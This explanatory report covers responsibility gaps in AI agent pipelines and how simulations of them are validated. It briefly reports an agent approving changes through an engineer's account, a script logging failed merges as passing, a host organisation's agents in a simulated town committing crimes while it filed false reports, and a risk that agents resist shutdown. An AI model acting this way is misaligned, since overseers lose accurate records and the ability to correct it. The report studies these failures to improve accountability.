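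Treude thinks this allocation made sense when a person wrote the code and the tool suggested the next few lines. It is harder to defend when an agent plans and carries out the change. Treude suggests recording responsibility separately for starting an action, approving a plan, carrying it out and merging the result. Such a record would have shown who decided on Bashi's 71 changes, as long as no agent could write the record itself.

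### Incidents whose cause is uncertain

In November 2026, Americans lost access to bank accounts, flights and email in rapid succession. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reported that the outages were probably unconnected. According to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), AI contributed indirectly to some of them. It had found security flaws, and some of the fixes that IT teams rushed to install caused systems to fail. If a database listed such a case as an AI failure, a reader might blame the program that correctly found the flaw rather than the company that installed a faulty fix.

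Incident collections also favour failures that are easy to notice. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents from deployed agents, including runaway loops and exhausted budgets, which show up on a bill. An approval that nobody read leaves no such trace unless something later goes wrong, so a modeller who took rates from the catalogue would probably underestimate how common responsibility gaps are.

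Most of the logs that could correct this are private. Manji can't release Bashi's transcripts, partly because of client confidentiality, and had no access to the transcripts stored on the engineers' computers. Logs can also be wrong. On 1 October, a script at Bashi recorded four merges as passing their tests, but three had failed and the fourth had not been tested before the merge.

Even with a full log, people can reasonably disagree about the cause of a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) collected 289 logs with several annotators' views, because the step that counts as the mistake depends on what each annotator thinks the agents should have done. Logs may also be deleted before anyone investigates. Claude Code, which Bashi's agents ran on, deletes its transcripts after about 30 days. If the clinic used the same tool and discovered its leak two months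 late, it might have no record of why the coding agent chose a public address.

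## Whether the simulations predict where gaps open

Few deployed pipelines leave public records good enough to check a forecast against, so modellers have mostly relied on weaker evidence, such as whether a model's rules seem sensible and its output resembles something already known. A model may meet both standards and still be unable to predict where a clinic will next have a leak that no one is responsible for.

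### How modellers judge a model

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) uses a standard called operational validity, which requires a model's output to be accurate enough for its intended purpose across the conditions it is meant to cover. A simulation needs little accuracy to illustrate how blame can be misplaced, but it needs a lot if the clinic will use it to decide which approval step to change.

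Augustijn's teaching slides in *ABM3* list four kinds of validation: input, process, descriptive output and predictive output. Process validation concerns the rules. The web page *Empirical Validation and Verification* summarises the modeller Joshua Epstein's test, which requires plausible agents following plausible rules to produce the pattern in question: "if you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it". But producing a pattern shows only that the rules are sufficient. Larooij and Törnberg point out that different sets of rules can produce the same result. For example, Ng and Clifton's bystander data fitted both a fear of embarrassment and a simple rule that people help less in larger groups.

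Input validation concerns the parameters. Schein and colleagues took their two retention rates from an experiment but chose the spread of skill and the amount of luck themselves. Each free choice makes a good fit weaker evidence for the model, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any data. Larooij and Törnberg quote John von Neumann on this point.

For descriptive output, the model has to reproduce observed patterns. *Pattern oriented modelling* recommends matching several patterns at once, which also narrows down the unknown parameters. A model of the clinic might have to use the same settings to reproduce the share of flags the engineer reads, the length of her queue and the number of leaks found later. *Methods that support the validation of agent-based models* (Collins, Koehler and Lynch, 2024) reviews other aids, including causal analysis and role-playing.

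Predicting new data is the hardest test, and the one the clinic cares about. Hassan, Arroyo and colleagues (2013) thought agent-based modellers needed help with prediction, so they borrowed guidelines from professional forecasting in *Asking the Oracle*. Among the models of AI agents, Yu, Lu and colleagues' came closest to predicting new data, by ranking how strongly set-ups would spread errors on held-out questions. Flint and colleagues' simulated naming games also matched groups of real language models. Neither model includes a rule for who is responsible.

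### Five predictions and their closest tests

The models make five main predictions about when responsibility gaps open or close. Two of them concern remedies, better records and penalties.

*AUDITA* (2026), a formal method for auditing groups of agents, gives each party a responsibility score based on the records. Deleting records widens the score into a range, while forged entries that fail verification leave it unchanged. Better records should therefore give a more definite verdict. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) represents accountability as a Markov chain, a series of stages with a probability of moving from each to the next. The chain starts with a person delegating a task and ends with sanctions and an update to the agent, and there is no accountability without a sanction.

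In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested both remedies in a simulated town where AI agents can talk, work, vote, steal and set fire to buildings. They used only Grok models, because an earlier town of Grok agents had been especially violent. Over four studies and 79 runs, they compared ways of enforcing the rules. Signing every action cryptographically did not reduce crime when nothing used the signatures. When victims could report crimes from anywhere, 92% of reports were proved using a shared record, compared with 42% using witnesses alone. Fewer crimes occurred with the record in four of five pairs of runs, but a result at least that favourable would occur about 19% of the time even if the record made no difference.

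Sanctions did not change the behaviour of the agents that received them. In the third study, the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. But one agent, whose prompt encouraged it to offend, received 54 of the 57 sanctions, so the result is weak evidence about other agents. Two of the three researchers had also designed the record system.

| Prediction | Model | Closest test | Did it measure the same thing? | Score |
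|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single authority closes the gap | Naumov and Tao's elected dictatorship | Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead | No. The theorem is about who could have settled the outcome, and the test counted sepsis cases caught | Untested as a forecast, though a lead helped |
| Longer chains dilute responsibility | Sun's accountability weights | Arslan's supply chain | No. The number of companies changed, but every chain had six links | Untested |
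| A gap opens past a certain review load | Romanchuk and Bondar's threshold | Honeycomb's records of merges and incidents | No. They don't show whether the approver understood each change | Untested |
| Better records restore accountability | *AUDITA* | Arslan's comparison of reports with raw documents | Partly. It measured whether an auditor found the fault, not whether anyone answered for it | Supported for tracing faults in some cases |
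| Penalties restore accountability | *Can AI be Accountable?* | Hyland-Wood and colleagues' sanctions | Partly. It measured reoffending, not whether anyone gave an account | Some evidence against penalising AI agents |

Naumov and Tao's theorem is proved, but it may not predict what agents will do. A single authority can itself cause the trouble. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' last study, one organisation hosted the town's records and cheated. It let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The host was clearly in charge, but nobody could hold it to account. When every organisation checked the shared record for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs.

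The prediction about longer chains is ambiguous because the models disagree. If every party in a chain passes on 80% of the authority it receives, Sun's formula gives the last agent a 51% share in a chain of three agents and 26% in a chain of six, so responsibility is diluted. *AUDITA* includes a test case in which one agent introduces an error and the others faithfully pass it on. Every agent gets the full score of 1 because the harm would not have occurred without that agent, so lengthening such a chain adds responsible parties without reducing anyone's share. Neither result is a gap, and an experimenter would have to define "dilution" before testing it.

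Romanchuk and Bondar's threshold is still theoretical. Honeycomb's incidents showed no sudden jump as merges increased, and neither of Bashi's engineers reported reading every line, even though their workload was modest. The clinic should therefore expect a gradual rise in gaps as well as a possible threshold.

Raw documents helped Arslan's auditor a great deal with the GPT chains, where the agents' reports were poor, but hardly at all with the Claude chains. Records also help only if someone uses them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analyses 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In most of them, the record already contained evidence that could have stopped the failure, but no agent used it. In a third of the runs, agents detected a fault but never fixed it.

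The evidence on penalties fits Alqithami's simulation, in which penalties alone did not reduce violations. A possible reason, according to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), is that AI agents don't value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how a fine or confinement would deter them. Training them to value these things could backfire, for instance by giving them a reason to resist shutdown. Another simulation, *Deliberative Curation* (2026), includes escalating sanctions, but in 500 rounds no agent misbehaved enough to trigger one, partly because a reputation system had already reduced the influence of troublesome agents.

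None of this shows that penalties on people or companies are ineffective. A fine might lead the clinic to hire a second engineer even if no sanction would affect its coding agent. Bovens's definition of accountability requires that consequences be possible, not that they improve behaviour, so a sanction could make an agent more accountable without making it safer.

### Language models in place of people

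Experiments with people such as the clinic's engineer, its director and the regulator are slow and expensive, so modellers increasingly use language models to play such roles. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed these simulations and found that many modellers judged them by whether the behaviour seemed believable. Even the most rigorous checks did not establish operational validity. Language models are opaque, can produce different outputs from the same input, and may repeat an event from their training data instead of simulating it.

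A simulated engineer who sounds believable is weak evidence that real engineers would act the same way. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) points out that many different decision rules can produce equally plausible text. A simulated engineer might explain her approval well and still respond to a growing queue in a way no real engineer would. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) similarly warns against treating a model's ability to produce a pattern as evidence that it has the right mechanism.

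*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested whether language models show classic psychological effects or have merely learned about them. In some trials the prompt named the famous experiment, while in others it gave the same task without mentioning psychology. The table compares results for the textbook versions with gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to typical results for people.

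| Effect | People | Model, experiment not named | Model, experiment named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: giving a wrong answer because everyone else did | about 37% | 0% | 83% |
| Framing: choosing a sure option more often when the prompt describes it as a gain rather than a loss | about 50 points | 2 points | 62 points |
| Sunk cost: continuing a failing project more often after investing in it | about 35 points | 0 points | 0 points |

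When the model conformed, it sometimes wrote the correct answer and then wrote that it would follow the group. Two Llama models hardly conformed whether or not the prompt named the experiment, but one conformed in 46% of trials when the prompt also included an instruction to value group harmony. That rate fell to 4% when invented symbols replaced the lines from the original experiment, which suggests that the model was recalling that experiment.

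Bose plans a bystander test but has not yet run it. Until someone does, modellers should be wary of telling a language model that it is a bystander in a study of diffused responsibility, because the model might produce the textbook effect only because the prompt cued it. Removing the label would not make the model a good substitute for an engineer either, since in Bose's tests the human effects often disappeared without such labels.

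A simulation can also get the overall result right for the wrong reasons. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave 800 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B a task that 764 people had already done. Each player chose one of nine places to look for food, and places with better rewards had a higher risk of predator attack. The players first played alone and then in pairs, with each pair going to the midpoint of its two choices. The players then divided the credit or blame for the result.

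As in the human pairs, bold agents became more cautious and cautious ones bolder. But people also moved towards a partner who had moved towards them in the previous round, while the agents showed no detectable reciprocity. A modeller who compared only average positions would have missed this difference and might have wrongly predicted what happens when one partner suddenly changes behaviour. In the clinic, such a change could be an engineer starting to check more carefully after the checking agent misses something.

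The agents' statements about responsibility also predicted their behavior poorly. Both people and agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures. People who gave more weight to their partner's interests showed this bias less. In the agents, this link was weaker, and it disappeared after the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. So asking the clinic's agents how responsible they feel after a leak may reveal little about how they will behave next time. This evidence comes from one model, and the researchers had assigned its agents fixed attitudes to risk.

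Simulated people also tend to be too similar. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites a review in which most studies found less variation among language models than among people. That could badly distort a simulation of witnesses. In Ng and Clifton's model, it was far less likely that anyone would help when the four witnesses were similar than when they were varied. Simulating near-identical reviewers could likewise make a real department look much more passive than it is.

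The choice of language model matters too. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that some models, but not all, differed significantly from matched people in the opinions they held after a discussion. To check a model before using it, modellers can run HumanStudy-Bench (*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, 2026), a platform that rebuilds published experiments for language models and compares the results with the human findings one hypothesis at a time.

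### Why a measured rate may not transfer

Real language models can serve as the coding and checking agents without substituting for people. But a rate measured in one experiment may still be wrong for the clinic, because it depends on the combination of task, prompt and model.

Even the layout of a prompt can change a simulation's results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They described the same strategic, payoff-seeking player in prose, as a bulleted list or as a table. Changing only the format shifted GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points, but the same change shifted another model's rate by 1 point.

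Closely related models can also differ. When Arslan screened models for the supply chain, GPT-4.1 mini raised an alarm in 17.1% of its requests from faulty runs, and the smaller GPT-4.1 nano never did. If the clinic switched its checking agent to a cheaper version, the share of leaks that the agent flags (*q* in the clinic's simulation) could fall to zero without any change to the pipeline's structure.

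A tendency on one task also does not reliably carry over to another. Bose's models almost never followed a wrong majority when the prompt did not name the experiment, but in Shehata and Li's test, GPT-5.4 often gave a wrong code after reading that two auditors had agreed on it. The two tests differed in difficulty as well as in models. Bose's models had the evidence directly in front of them, while GPT-5.4 had to piece it together from a long log. Results also varied by task within a single model. Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of Mythos Preview agents did far worse than a single agent on sepsis but nearly as well on news.

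Ye and colleagues think the strength of a claim should depend on how many such variations it has survived. A simulation used to suggest an idea needs only modest checks, one used to explain a mechanism needs more, and one used to guide a decision needs the most. A forecast that led the clinic to remove its engineer from routine approvals would be in the last group, so the modeller should at least rerun the simulation with different prompt layouts, fault types and model versions, and report the range of results.

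### A test of the forecasts

A single literature search found no study that predicted responsibility gaps in advance and then checked the prediction in a deployed pipeline, though it could have missed one. The two closest studies predict failures, but not whether anyone will be responsible for them. *AgentForesight* (2026) presents a model that monitors a team of agents and decides at each step whether to let it continue or raise an alarm. *Dream2Discern* (2026) also predicts failures during a run, using existing collections of agent logs. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of a system in real use, but explains its 22 incidents after the fact. The failures that stayed hidden longest arose between parts of the system, such as the stored code and the deployed version. A modeller could use that finding to predict where failures will stay hidden in another system.

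The clinic could run the missing test on a copy of its pipeline with invented patients. It might compare four structures:

- the engineer alone can stop a change
- she can stop it only after a flag
- she or the checking agent can stop it
- the engineer alone can stop it, but one coding agent is also the safety lead for the whole page

Before the first run, the modeller would publish a forecast of the share of planted faults that will go unowned in each structure and the step where most of them will get through. A fault could count as unowned if it goes live and no one with valid authority to accept the change had examined it properly. The researchers should also record who was counterfactually responsible. By that measure, no gap can exist when the engineer is free to refuse every change, so the two definitions would produce very different forecasts for the same pipeline.

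Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, propose a way to establish who has valid authority. They call a person or formal role that can accept or reject the remaining risk of a change a "responsibility anchor", and the way an organisation distributes that power its "responsibility topology". In a single-centre topology, one anchor can overrule everyone else. In a multi-anchor topology, at least two anchors have a say that the others can't normally override. The number of AI agents doesn't affect the topology, so a founder who goes from one coding agent to twenty still has a single centre.

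Wang and Liu identify the anchors by comparing the written rules, the software's permissions and what people actually do. If these conflict, the change has no valid route to acceptance until someone resolves the conflict. This would happen at the clinic if its rules named the engineer but an agent approved changes through her account, as an agent did through Manji's account at Bashi. A change that is only waiting for a valid anchor to decide is pending and does not count as a gap.

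Several of their measures would suit the trial:

| Measure | What the clinic would record |
|---|---|
| Missing or invalid acceptor | Faulty changes that go live without valid acceptance from every required person |
| Responsibility orphan | An area, such as patient privacy, whose anchor has left without a valid replacement |
| Acceptance latency | The time between a change being ready for a decision and someone accepting it |
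| Takeover time | How long a new person needs to gain access, stop the agents and restore the service |

Adding the measure of attribution completeness from *Auditable Agents* could show whether an investigator can recover the whole chain afterwards. Wang and Liu have not tested their framework, but they specify that it would count against the framework if topology did not help predict delays, the quality of checking or how well a service survives a change of staff, after accounting for the size of the team and the system.

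The trial would need a fairly large number of runs. Suppose the modeller predicts that 20% of planted faults will go unowned in one structure and 30% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive, the clinic would need

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

runs per structure, or 1,160 for all four. Telling 20% from 25% would take about 1,090 runs per structure. Comparing three alternatives with the current structure also creates more chances for a false positive, and a standard correction for this raises the original figure from 290 to about 390.

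Planting faults saves a lot of time, because if only 2% of ordinary changes leaked, the clinic would have to process 14,500 of them to see 290 leaks. But it couldn't plant a fault in every change, or the engineer would soon expect one. If one change in ten had a planted fault, she would receive 2,900 changes per structure. Reading them properly, at 15 minutes each, would take 725 hours, so the clinic would probably need several engineers and would have to vary their workload deliberately.

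The 290 runs should also use many different faults, since repeating one fault would mostly measure how easy that fault is to spot. Some faults should come from the clinic's own past mistakes, in case the planted ones leave telltale signs like those Xu and Gao found. Even with varied faults, each structure would need more than a handful of runs, because Hyland-Wood and colleagues saw large differences between runs with identical rules.

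The clinic should then compare the simulation's forecast with a much simpler one, which assumes that every structure will have the current pipeline's rate of unowned faults. Unless the simulation's forecast is more accurate, the clinic has no reason to use it to choose a structure. If it is, the clinic could adopt the structure with the lowest rate and keep the forecast unchanged for the first months of live use. Leaks that patients, staff or auditors later discovered would show whether a forecast that was accurate for planted faults was also accurate for real ones.
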